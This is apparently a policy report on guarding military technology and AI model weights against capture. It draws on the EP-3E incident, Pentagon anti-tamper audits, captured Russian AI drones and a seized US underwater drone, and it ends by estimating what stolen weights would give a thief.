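Protecting secrets can also conflict with protecting people. The squadron's plan explicitly put the crew's safety first. Some former officers thought Osborn should have accepted more risk. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, said in 2014 that Osborn should have come down in the sea or landed anywhere but China, and later suggested Vietnam, about 180 miles away. Osborn, who had 23 other people on board, answered that a sea landing would have killed everyone and that the aircraft was coming apart. The investigators praised his flying. A pilot in his position has to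 weigh the lives on board against secrets whose exact value he cannot know.

Poor inventories cause trouble both before and after capture. A crew that doesn't know what it is carrying can't tell when it has destroyed everything. The list that the EP-3E's crew left in Okinawa named publications and computers, but not all the files on the disks. Neither the crew nor the ground staff knew everything that was on the portable computers, some of which held fragments of deleted files.

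The investigators learned about some of the classified material only when the aircraft came back. If China had kept the computers, the investigators would have had to rely even more on the crew's fading memories. They recommended copying every disk exactly before each mission and keeping the copies on the ground. This would not protect any secrets, but the owner could at least find out what it had lost.

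### Erasing a copy of a model's weights

A company that keeps copies of a model at several sites can tolerate false alarms much better than an aircraft crew can, because erasing one copy only interrupts service at that site for some hours or days. Erasing a copy could be reasonable even at a one-in-ten chance of capture, odds at which no commander would blow up an $80 million aircraft.

The advantage has limits. A model still in training may exist in only one or two places, so erasing its latest version could waste weeks of computing. Backups reduce that risk, but each one is another copy to guard. If erasure is easy to set off, an attacker who cannot steal the model may be able to shut down the site by triggering it.

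Erasure also has to finish before the captor takes control, and weights are large. Overwriting two terabytes of weights on a drive that writes two gigabytes a second would take almost 17 minutes, more than half the time the EP-3E spent in the air after the collision. A data centre can erase many drives at once, but a few slow or faulty ones could leave a complete copy behind.

Destroying a key is much faster. If the owner has encrypted the stored weights, erasing every copy of a short key makes them unreadable. The investigators recommended essentially this for laptops in 2001. Machines running the model still hold readable weights, so the owner has to clear those too, normally by shutting the machines down.

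The owner would also have to decide who gives the order. Staff facing armed soldiers may reasonably put their own safety first, as the squadron's plan told the EP-3E's crew to do. A command from another site spares them that choice, but the attacker may cut the connection before it arrives. Machines could instead erase their keys if they lose contact for too long. Ordinary network faults would then trigger erasure too, a risk that only an owner with good backups might accept.

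An erase command deletes only the copies that somebody has listed. Developers may keep older versions of a model, copies on test machines and temporary files that nobody remembers making. These are like the forgotten files on the EP-3E's laptops, except that any one of them may contain the whole model.

Emergency destruction can help when soldiers approach a data centre or someone captures a device, because those events give a warning. It does much less against an insider or remote intruder who has already copied the weights, because the owner cannot erase a copy on the thief's machine. After a seizure, blank drives are weak evidence that the erasure worked in time, since the captor could have copied the drives and then wiped them. China apparently copied the EP-3E's disks before breaking them. To know whether the erasure succeeded, the owner needs a record, kept elsewhere, of when each machine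 finished erasing and when the captor first got access.

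## Anti-tamper design and what audits found

Emergency destruction works only if a crew or a trigger acts in time, while anti-tamper protection has to work later, when the weapon is already in a captor's laboratory. Anti-tamper measures are design features that deter, delay, detect or respond to attempts to study or alter a device. The Pentagon told its armed services to start using them in 1999, and congressional auditors have twice examined how well they did so. Evidence of whether the measures have ever worked against a real captor is much harder to find.

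The Department of Defense defines anti-tamper as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical technology. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, wrote in 2004 that the techniques "will not prevent exploitation" but should delay or discourage it. GAO's version is probably more realistic, because a captor who has the object, a good laboratory and plenty of time can keep trying. The designer mostly hopes that whatever the captor learns will come too late to be useful.

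### Deciding what to protect, and for how long

The Pentagon tries to protect only some parts of a weapon. The program manager, the official in charge of the weapon's development, first identifies its critical program information, the parts whose loss would deprive the United States of a military advantage. These can include software algorithms and specific hardware, according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for staff who buy weapons.

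If a new missile can distinguish real aircraft from decoys, the algorithm that does this probably counts as critical program information. The coordinates of today's target don't count, because they are operational information, and neither does an ordinary commercial battery.

The manager then judges the risk to each item. Losing an item matters more if the United States would need a lot of time and money to regain its advantage. The manager also considers how likely an adversary is to get the weapon through battlefield loss or export. DAU tells programmes to assume by default that the weapon is as exposed as one sold abroad. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses which adversaries want the technology and have the skill to extract it.

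After that, the manager chooses the protections and writes them into an anti-tamper plan, which also covers testing and, where relevant, cryptographic keys. The Department of Defense directive requires people from outside the programme to evaluate the result. Officials must also confirm that a weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements before anyone exports it.

The protection has to last until the owner can field a replacement. In a hypothetical case, the missile's maker needs four years to field a better algorithm, and a captor with an unprotected missile would need one year to find a countermeasure. The protection then has to delay the captor by about three years. The Pentagon provides its detailed guidelines on consequence and exposure only on request.

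Whether an item needs protection can change while the weapon is in service. In *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022), the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper listed events that should prompt a programme to reconsider: commercial technology may catch up, the protection may become obsolete, or an adversary may already have obtained the technology. In the first and last cases, it may make sense to stop protecting the item and save the money.

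The Pentagon's categories leave a gap for AI, because unmodified commercial products don't count as critical program information. On a plain reading, a drone's off-the-shelf computer needs no anti-tamper protection, and perhaps neither does a commercial model that the armed forces run without modifying it. The case for requiring protection would be stronger if they had trained the model further on secret data.

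### The main kinds of protection

Officials usually classify the techniques that protect a particular weapon, since knowing them could help a captor. But the general kinds are public.

A sensing enclosure surrounds the electronics and detects when someone opens or pierces it. A simpler protection is a coating, which GAO describes as a thin opaque layer on microelectronic components that makes them difficult to remove or dissect without great damage.

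Encrypted memory keeps software and data unreadable to anyone who copies the storage. Operators on the Pueblo entered each new key into the cipher machines, but a missile or drone that has to start by itself may need to carry its key, which an enemy could then capture along with the weapon.

When a device runs its encrypted software, a protected processor decrypts it inside the chip, so readable instructions never travel across the circuit board.

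Zeroization is the rapid erasure of keys or other secrets from a device's memory. The EP-3E crew did it by hand, but a device can also do it automatically when a sensor detects tampering. A false alarm, perhaps set off by a careless mechanic, may disable a working weapon until someone reloads its secrets.

Designers can combine these measures. In GAO's example, a programme encrypts the critical data on a chip and covers the chip with a protective coating, so a captor has to get past both.

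In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a more drastic programme, Vanishing Programmable Resources, to develop electronics that work normally until they receive a signal and then fall apart. A year earlier, John Rogers of the University of Illinois and his colleagues had described silicon circuits thin enough to dissolve in water. DARPA also wanted electronics that would break up on command in a dry place.

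In September 2015, researchers from PARC, a Xerox company, demonstrated a chip mounted on highly stressed glass. On command, the glass shattered into tiny fragments within about ten seconds, destroying the chip. DARPA reported the next month that its programme had also produced small plastic panels that turn directly from a solid into a gas. It then started another programme, ICARUS, to build small aircraft that would deliver supplies and then disappear.

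The PARC chip needed no explosive, which removes one of the dangers that made earlier self-destruct devices unpopular. It still needed something to trigger the shattering at the right moment. The published demonstrations also used small samples, whereas a complete weapon computer has to survive years of heat, cold and vibration without shattering by accident.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate shows

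The best-known public test of such protections comes from a civilian government standard, FIPS 140-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2019. It sets four levels of requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data.

| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
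| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show if someone has broken in |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists entry, with automatic erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers erasure, with protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

Level 2 seals are useful in an office, where someone will eventually notice a broken one, but not on a captured device, which its owner will never see again. Level 4 is the closest to what a battlefield device needs, since its designers assume that nobody is guarding the module.

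To get a certificate, a manufacturer sends its module to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against the requirements. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then review the results. So a certificate is good evidence that an independent laboratory examined a particular version of the module and found it had the required features. It doesn't show how long the module would hold out against a state with several examples to practise on, and the standard includes a warning that meeting its requirements is not enough to make a module secure.

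A module's overall level can also be misleading about its physical protection. The overall level is the lowest of the module's ratings in several areas, so the physical protection may be better than it suggests. A software-only module has no physical rating.

Certificates also cover only what is inside the module's defined boundary. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, researchers at Cambridge University, extracted keys from an IBM security processor whose hardware had a Level 4 certificate under an earlier version of the standard. They exploited a flaw in banking software that ran on the processor, without opening the enclosure. In 2010 the German company SySS found that it could unlock several makes of encrypted USB drive without the password. The drives had Level 2 certificates, but the flaw was in software outside the certified module. In both cases the physical protection may have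 been as good as the certificate implied.

### The 2004 audit

The Pentagon had problems with anti-tamper well before anyone attacked a device. In 2003, GAO's auditors interviewed officials and collected data from 17 weapons programmes. Twelve reported having critical technologies, and the auditors studied six in depth. They chose these six to cover different kinds of weapon and stages of development, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. The auditors examined how the Pentagon managed its anti-tamper policy and did not test whether any protection would resist a captor.

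Officials often disagreed about which technologies were critical. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another treated a whole system as one critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15. Two managers said their systems had none, until a Pentagon committee that oversees stealth technology told them to reconsider.

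In the most worrying case, two services used the same critical technology, but only one had identified and protected it. An adversary could have learned about both systems by studying the unprotected one. The services eventually protected both, but an intelligence official told GAO that it could happen again. This problem applies even more directly to AI developers, because a thief needs only the least protected copy of a model's weights.

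Some managers also wrongly thought that the policy applied only to classified technology. One said his weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified. His programme had lost about 30 systems in operations, and the Pentagon had reported that adversaries were trying to reverse engineer the technology.

Managers had trouble finding guidance. The Pentagon had an anti-tamper handbook, but it contained classified information and few offices had a copy. Many officials did not know that the Defense Intelligence Agency would help them identify critical technologies if they asked. The Air Force office that ran anti-tamper policy for the whole Pentagon had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year. Nobody had a complete list of which technologies each programme had protected.

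Most of the programmes that GAO visited had to pay for protection from their own budgets. One estimated that protection would require another $56 million, or 10 per cent, and was waiting for separate funding before attempting it. In a second programme, protection raised the total unit cost by an estimated 10 per cent, and officials worried that their largest customer would buy fewer. A third received a contractor's estimate of $35 million, rejected some of the proposed techniques and signed a contract for $12.5 million. The work still contributed to a six-month delay. So the protection a weapon gets can depend on its programme's budget as well as on the risk.

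Programmes that started late had more trouble. One had just received approval to begin development when the 1999 policy came out, and its officials thought it was already too late to add protection. They got a temporary waiver and planned to add it only if the weapon was approved for export. Another programme's plan to protect two technologies for export would cost an estimated $87 million, half of it for testing, and might take five years.

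The techniques could also damage a weapon. In one programme, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the other engineers, who discovered just before production that the coating made the system malfunction. The programme had to get permission to run a test without the coating. A second programme tried a general-purpose coating, which also caused malfunctions. The programme asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor then developed a coating and other protections that worked.

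A third programme needed a technique for miniature components that was due in 2002 but was delayed until 2006. In the meantime, American personnel would lock the equipment in a guarded room whenever it was abroad. Pentagon officials admitted that this could be less reliable than built-in protection.

GAO made five recommendations, and the Pentagon fully accepted four. The Pentagon resisted having experts centrally review what each programme had identified as critical, and proposed a standard process instead. GAO thought the process would help but would not be enough to prevent cases where one service protected a technology and another left it exposed.

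### The 2008 follow-up and later complaints

Four years later GAO checked on progress by reviewing documents and interviewing Pentagon officials and a cross-section of programme offices. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) recommended that the Pentagon issue department-wide direction on how to carry out the policy, with definitions of critical program information and critical technologies. It also recommended giving managers more tools for deciding what to protect.

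GAO now lists both recommendations as implemented. The evidence for the first is a manual that the Pentagon was still writing when GAO last updated the entry. The Pentagon expected to finish it in October 2013, more than five years after the audit. For the second, the Pentagon issued guidelines and created a two-day course.

Woods reported in 2022 that Pentagon policies still used several different definitions of critical program information. The National Defense Industrial Association, which represents defence companies, had complained that identification of this information was often not "accurate, consistent, or repeatable". GAO had found a similar problem almost 20 years earlier.

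GAO feared that programmes would leave critical technologies unprotected, while the companies argued that unnecessary anti-tamper work on old technology took money from new weapons. The companies have an interest in fewer requirements, but both complaints can be true, because if managers cannot agree on what is critical, some will protect too much and others too little.

Woods described a proposal to narrow the term so that anti-tamper rules would cover only "technology advantage elements", the parts of a finished weapon that an adversary could reverse engineer after getting hold of it. Design documents and manufacturing know-how would stay under other security rules. This would make sense for hardware, since encrypting a missile's memory doesn't protect blueprints on a contractor's computer.

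### Policy in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has not yet replaced the main rules. In June 2026 the anti-tamper directive was still the 2015 text with minor changes from December 2020, according to the Department of War's *DoW Directives*. (The Department of Defense adopted "Department of War" as a second name in September 2025.) The instruction on critical program information also dates from 2015 and was last changed in October 2020, according to the department's *DoW Issuances*.

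Woods said in 2022 that officials were updating the directive. According to a Pentagon briefing published by NDIA (2023), it needed updating partly because it still assigns overall responsibility for anti-tamper to an under secretary whose office the Pentagon split in two in 2018.

Spending has grown faster than the rules have changed. The central anti-tamper programme spent $25.7 million in 2014 and $49.3 million in 2024, according to HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, which compiles official budget data. Congress approved $65.8 million for 2025, and the Pentagon requested $63.0 million for 2026. The money pays for new sensors, secure processors, laboratory equipment, and experts who review each programme's plan and check its protections. It doesn't cover the cost of protecting individual weapons, which can exceed the whole central budget, as the $87 million estimate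 in GAO's audit shows.

The bigger recent changes concern arms exports. Since 2005 the Pentagon has reserved the right, in its arms-sales manual, to put anti-tamper features in weapons sold to foreign governments, according to Kohler's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*. In November 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a reorganisation of arms sales in a Department of War memorandum, *Unifying the Department's Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise to Improve Efficiency*. The department was revising its policies so that designers would prepare weapons for export from the start of development, and was putting much more money into features that make export possible.

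The memorandum calls for considering technology security early, though it does not mention anti-tamper by name. GAO wanted much the same in 2004, when its auditors found that programmes were adding protection late and paying more for it. An executive order in February 2026 went further by creating a task force to make sure priority weapons are exportable, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Seeks to Establish America First Arms Transfer Strategy*.

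Hegseth also moved the agency that guards against unwanted technology transfer from the Pentagon's policy office to the acquisition office, alongside the agency that manages arms sales, as Lopez reported in *DOW Restructures Foreign Military Sales, Prioritizes Speed, Efficiency*. This could help engineers and security staff plan together, but it could also weaken protection, because an office under pressure to sell weapons quickly has less reason to let a security requirement delay a sale. Under the 2015 directive, the policy office is still expected to make sure that weapons meet their anti-tamper requirements before export.

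More exports would put more American weapons in places where other people can take them apart. In November 2025, the United States already had more than 16,000 open government-to-government arms sales, worth $903 billion.

### Evidence from real captures

No public case clearly shows automatic anti-tamper protection defeating a state that had captured the device. The EP-3E's cipher machines come closest, but the crew erased the keys by hand and the United States soon replaced them, so nobody had to rely on a sensor or a coating to keep China out.

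Clear failures are almost as hard to find. In February 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial footage that Iran said it had decoded from the memory of the captured RQ-170. If the claim is true, the footage could equally mean that Iran defeated the drone's protection or that the designers had left some of the memory unprotected, because the United States has not published what protection the drone had. Other captured devices had little protection to test, including at least one drone computer with unencrypted storage.

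A captor's failure to copy a weapon is also weak evidence that anti-tamper worked, since industrial shortages may explain the failure just as well. And a captor that had found a countermeasure would have good reason to keep it secret.

Owners also have reasons to keep quiet about whether a protection worked. Announcing a success would show the captor which part of the device was worth more effort, and admitting a failure would alarm allies and encourage other captors. The Pentagon does expect to learn of some tampering attempts. Its directive requires the policy office to adjust international policy in response to "tamper events", and exported equipment may show signs of interference when it comes back for repair, though a missile captured by an enemy will not come back.

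The public evidence for anti-tamper consists mostly of official aims and laboratory results. The laboratory results deserve more weight because someone independent has at least tried the device. The Pentagon's own evaluations are probably closer than a FIPS 140-3 test to what a captor would do, but the Pentagon does not publish them. An outsider deciding whether to put valuable model weights on a device that an enemy might capture has no public figure for how long the protection would last.

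## AI systems that states have already captured

Russia has been flying AI models into Ukraine on attack drones since at least February 2025, and Ukrainian specialists have recovered some of the computers that run them. Ukrainian officials say at least one of these computers was unencrypted, so they could read it without breaking any protection. In September 2026, Iran said it had captured an American underwater drone. The Pentagon said the drone was an older type with nothing sensitive on board.

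### The V2U

On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, published details of a Russian attack drone called the V2U. HUR had noticed it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and Russia first used it in combat in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who works with the Ukrainian military and has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that by mid-May Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

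HUR said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, as Hubina reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and cameras, mounted on a Chinese board. The drone also had a good camera, a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground, a single GPS module and a 128-gigabyte drive with images already loaded.

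HUR suggested that the V2U navigates by comparing its camera images with the stored images, which would let it keep flying when Ukraine jams GPS. The parts fit this explanation, but they don't show how advanced the software is. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons.

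Accounts conflict on whether a person can fly the V2U. HUR found a mobile-network router in it with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, and Long War Journal says an operator could use this link to steer the drone by hand. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) says instead that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Both may be right, because Russia has changed the design over time, so what a captor learns from a few drones may not hold for the next batch.

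In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, apparently after detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Long War Journal gave two possible explanations if the drones did find these targets by themselves. Their AI may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. Nobody could tell which explanation was right from the attack alone, but someone who could read the drone's list of targets might be able to.

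### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

A year later, Ukrainian specialists said they had read such a list on a much cheaper drone, the Molniya. Russian volunteers first built this foam and plywood aircraft in garages for about $300 each, and Russia launched around 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone. In April 2026 Bondar described the AI on the mass-produced versions as basic. After an operator chose a target, the drone followed that high-contrast moving shape even if it lost its radio link, but it did not recognise what the shape was.

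From May 2026 Russia tested a more autonomous Molniya over the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 3 July Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had hit a Ukrainian site. On 6 July another flew towards a petrol station, failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

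The New York Times published the Ukrainian findings on 24 August 2026. Most other coverage of the case retells that article, so its agreement with the article does not independently confirm the findings. The fullest retelling, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), lets readers separate what investigators read or saw from what they inferred.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The drones carried Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were |
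| The computer held images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials say specialists viewed them on an unencrypted module |
| Its developers had trained it to recognise certain kinds of target | Ukrainian officials say specialists read this in the code |
| No operator was controlling the drones | Inferred from the missing antennas, the radio silence of a group of about six drones, and the computers |
| On 6 July the drone was heading for propane tanks | Inferred, apparently from its training and its destination |

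The evidence for the hardware is the strongest, because Nvidia has no obvious reason to help Ukraine make its case. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the company told the newspaper it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track every resale. The evidence for what was on the computer is testimony from officials of a country at war, although they let reporters see the wreckage of two drones. Meduza notes that the drone that killed the three people was not one of those in the article.

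A missing antenna does not prove that AI guided the drone, since a drone can also fly to preset coordinates with a decades-old kind of autopilot. Such a drone might still use a Jetson Orin, because comparing camera images with stored terrain takes computing power, though DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that it would have no use for one. The code is therefore the most important evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need to recognise a propane tank.

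The code still can't show what happened in the last seconds of the flight. The drone crashed before it reached any tanks, and the public accounts mention no recording of its decisions. Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. That description seems fair, though Ukrainians still hold most of the documents.

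Guesses about a drone's AI made from the outside have often been wrong. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero said its Lancet drone had hit fast Ukrainian boats, which suggested good automatic guidance. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that in the published footage the Lancet moved more as if a person were steering it. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, had promoted AI features for its large Orion drone for years. Ukrainian specialists who examined Orions that had come down did not find the advanced computers such features normally need.

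### What an onboard model reveals

A model that recognises objects usually sorts what it sees into a fixed set of categories, so anyone who can read the set knows what its developers wanted it to find. The specialists reportedly found that the Molniya's categories included equipment at petrol stations. Russian drones had already hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, according to the acting mayor, so defenders hardly needed the code to know that the stations were in danger. The code added detail about which objects at a station the drone looked for, and evidence that a machine was making the final choice. It did not explain why Russia had picked petrol stations, and local air defence officials said they did not know.

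The images a captured drone stores for navigation show which area it was meant to cross, and perhaps how recent its owner's pictures of that area are. Defenders can also learn from them which countermeasures to stop relying on. If a drone uses neither GPS nor a radio link, defenders can't stop it by jamming or detect it by listening for radio signals, so they need other ways to find it and bring it down.

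On 6 July the drone visibly had trouble with a building in its path. A captor with a working copy of the model can look for weaknesses much more systematically, by showing it thousands of photographs of the captor's own sites in different weather and noting which ones it misses. American pilots learned the Zero's limits in a similar way, by flying one, but testing a model doesn't require a pilot, a runway or good weather. A researcher at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the newspaper that the Russians had trained the Molniya's system in simulation. If so, it would be worth testing how well the system performs in real streets.

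Such knowledge may not stay useful for long. The commander of the city's air defences, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so that they could fix them. Kronshtadt offers a system for retraining drones' neural networks on new images from the user's own aircraft, although Bondar found no public confirmation of which AI software the company's drones use. The Soviet Union had to build a new radar to correct the MiG-25's main weakness, whereas a developer can correct a weakness in a drone's model by retraining it and loading the new version before the next launch.

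If the module really was unencrypted, the model was probably as easy to copy as the images. A captor could then run it on another Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. But there is no published account of Ukraine extracting a model from a Russian drone and reusing it. In laboratories, researchers have recovered the structure of models, and sometimes their weights, from commercial devices.

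Ukraine may have little use for a copy except to test it. A model built to find Ukrainian petrol stations is of little help in attacking Russian forces, and Ukraine is already testing its own AI systems that select targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. A state with no such programme would gain more, because it would get a working example to learn from and train further. But much of the software might already be public. Bondar reports that Russian developers generally build on open-weight models from Western and Chinese companies. If a drone's model started as one of those, the captor would gain only what the Russians had added.

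**Where the parts came from.** Ukrainian specialists have also found Jetson Orins in a Shahed variant with a camera and in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome (Militarnyi, *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles*, 2026). Markings on the missile's module date it to March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and found that American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors. Tracing parts in this way helps governments that want to cut off the supply, and it requires no access to the software.

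### Why a drone might carry an unencrypted model

Russia has not explained why the module was unencrypted. It may have expected the warhead to destroy most of the computer, and so seen no point in paying for anti-tamper measures on such a cheap one-way attack drone. But Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-equipped drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Russia launches so many Molniyas that even a small share of duds would give Ukraine a steady supply of computers.

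Encryption would also have been awkward, because a drone that starts by itself would probably have to carry the decryption key. A developer testing an early version may also want its engineers to be able to open and change the software quickly.

Leaving the module readable may therefore have been sensible if the Russians expected to replace the model within weeks. It would have been less sensible if they kept using the same model for months, or if the computer held anything it did not need. The investigators of the EP-3E landing recommended that crews carry fewer secrets, and the same advice applies to drones. A drone's owner can load terrain images for one route instead of a whole region, and a model that recognises only that mission's targets.

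### The Dive-LD

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports that Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 19-foot underwater drone built by the Californian company Anduril. The Guards called it one of the most modern and intelligent American submarines and said it had "the latest technologies".

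A Pentagon spokesperson said that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the area, and that it was an older model that had collected no sensitive data and had no classified sonar or radar. The Pentagon did not respond to Iran's specific claims, and Reuters, for which Ali and Brock wrote, could not verify them.

Both governments had reasons to shade the story, since Iran gains prestige from a valuable catch and the Pentagon would like the loss to look trivial. Still, their accounts are easier to reconcile than they sound, because an older American drone with no classified sensors could contain plenty that Iran has not built itself. The Pentagon's statement also left out the software. Radio signals barely travel through seawater, so a craft that can spend ten days away from base and dive to 6,000 metres has to navigate using what it carries on board. The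 software that does this may be useful to Iran even if it is unclassified.

Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, considered the loss significant but pointed out that the Dive-LD was designed to be risked in contested waters. Its price of about $2.5 million, a small fraction of an EP-3E's, supports his point. It also has no crew for Iran to detain.

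But a navy that can fairly easily replace a $2.5 million drone may still be harmed by losing what the drone contains. If its navigation software is also in every newer model, one capture could help an enemy against all of them. The Pentagon's assurance that this was an older model is meaningful only if the newer ones don't share the features an enemy could exploit. The United States also had good reason to expect Iran to study the drone, because it had itself copied an Iranian design to make LUCAS, which it used against Iran that year.

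### Onboard and remote models

The designer of an autonomous weapon, such as a drone, can protect a valuable model from capture by keeping it in a data centre or a command vehicle, while the drone sends it pictures and receives instructions. An enemy that captures the drone then gets its radio and perhaps the password or key for the connection. The owner can cancel that password or key, much as the United States replaced its keys after losing the Pueblo.

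A drone that uses a remote model depends on its connection. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance institute GovAI, points out that enemies can jam or exploit this link. A model on the drone avoids the problem but has to be small, with narrower abilities. The V2U's mobile router had a fragile link because it relied on a SIM card from the country the drone was attacking.

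GovAI finds that small, narrow models can react quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions required on a battlefield. Large general-purpose models are better at such decisions, but they are too slow for many of a drone's tasks and have not yet proved reliable in changing conditions. Neither kind yet matches a human drone operator.

GovAI expects armed forces to combine large remote models with small onboard ones. For example, a remote model might plan a mission and choose the area to search, and an onboard one could take over for the final approach, when jamming is likely to be worst. An enemy who recovered the wreck would then get only the onboard model, which recognises vehicles or fuel tanks, and not the one that planned the attack.

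The companies with the best models have their own reasons to prefer running them remotely. GovAI says they may refuse to let anyone run their models on equipment in a combat zone because someone could steal the weights. They also put little effort into making their models efficient enough to run outside data centres. An armed force can avoid both problems by using open-weight models, and an enemy who captures one learns only what the user has added. But GovAI notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the US military has to choose between Chinese models and possibly weaker American ones.

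GovAI suggests that American developers consider building models for the military that need less computing power. A developer that did so would risk an enemy capturing some of these models, but would not have to expose its strongest model. If it distilled them from its strongest model, though, a captor would get some of that model's abilities.

### Why these captures say little about the largest models

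The strongest models have terabytes of weights, too much to fit on a drone like the V2U. Even without terrain images, its 128-gigabyte drive would hold about an eighth of a terabyte. A drone also needs enough fast memory to run the model, and larger models need heavier chips and more power. GovAI names memory as the main reason frontier models cannot run on board today.

Russia is also an unusual source of captured AI, because it is behind in frontier models and has concentrated on narrow military uses. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that this focus made Russia a leader in applying machine learning to war even though it lags in general AI. Its drones are therefore good evidence of what a cheap, specialised model can do, but they are poor evidence of what a rival would gain from stealing a model that can write software or do research. We also cannot infer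 from the lack of encryption on a Molniya how well a company guards such a model.

The difference in size will probably shrink. GovAI expects that, if current trends in hardware and efficiency continue, models as capable as today's frontier systems will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest. By then the strongest models in data centres will presumably be even better, and a captor may be able to download a model as good as any it finds in a wreck. For a few years, the more serious risk may come from larger equipment. GovAI expects the most sophisticated onboard AI to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive systems. These can carry bigger computers than a Molniya, and an enemy would try much harder to capture them.

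## Estimating how much capability a theft transfers

How much to spend on guarding a frontier model depends partly on what a thief would gain from it. The model's owner can use it, serve it to millions of people, adapt it to new work and train a better one. A state that steals the weights can use and adapt the model almost as well as the owner. But it can serve only as many people as its chips allow, and it needs much more than the weights to train a successor.

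### What the weights carry

A thief gets nearly all of a model's present abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" without further research. The thief may lack the scaffolding, the software that lets a model search, use tools and work through long tasks in stages. They count scaffolding among algorithmic insights, so it does not come with the weights. A thief can write its own or use a public version, but the stolen model may do worse on long tasks until that software is as good as the owner's.

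Serving a model to many users takes many chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If Chinese companies used all their chips as efficiently as American companies do, they could run about one copy of a stolen model for every seven the Americans could run. That would seriously handicap a state that wants to use the model throughout its economy. The owner probably also gets more out of each chip, because its methods for running the model quickly and cheaply are insights too.

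The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests that the thief could get around the shortage by distilling the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model. Distillation would help, but a small model usually keeps only some of the original's abilities.

A thief short of chips might also do much of its work on free models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports what it cost to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. At list prices, a long test run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to the chips each model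 needs. But a state with few chips could sensibly keep a stolen model for the problems that free ones can't solve.

A capable thief can readily adapt a stolen model. Some common methods leave most of the weights unchanged and train only a small added part, which takes far less computing than training a whole model. The thief needs some experience with this kind of training and suitable examples, perhaps documents in its own language or records of its own military's work. It can also make changes that the owner would never allow a customer to make.

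Stolen weights help least with training a successor, which takes data, a great deal of computing and good methods. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing as the leader to get the same result. A thief can learn some of the owner's methods by studying the weights, and can train its own model on the stolen model's outputs without the limits that paying customers face, but it still has to work out or steal most of the rest.

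### Months gained

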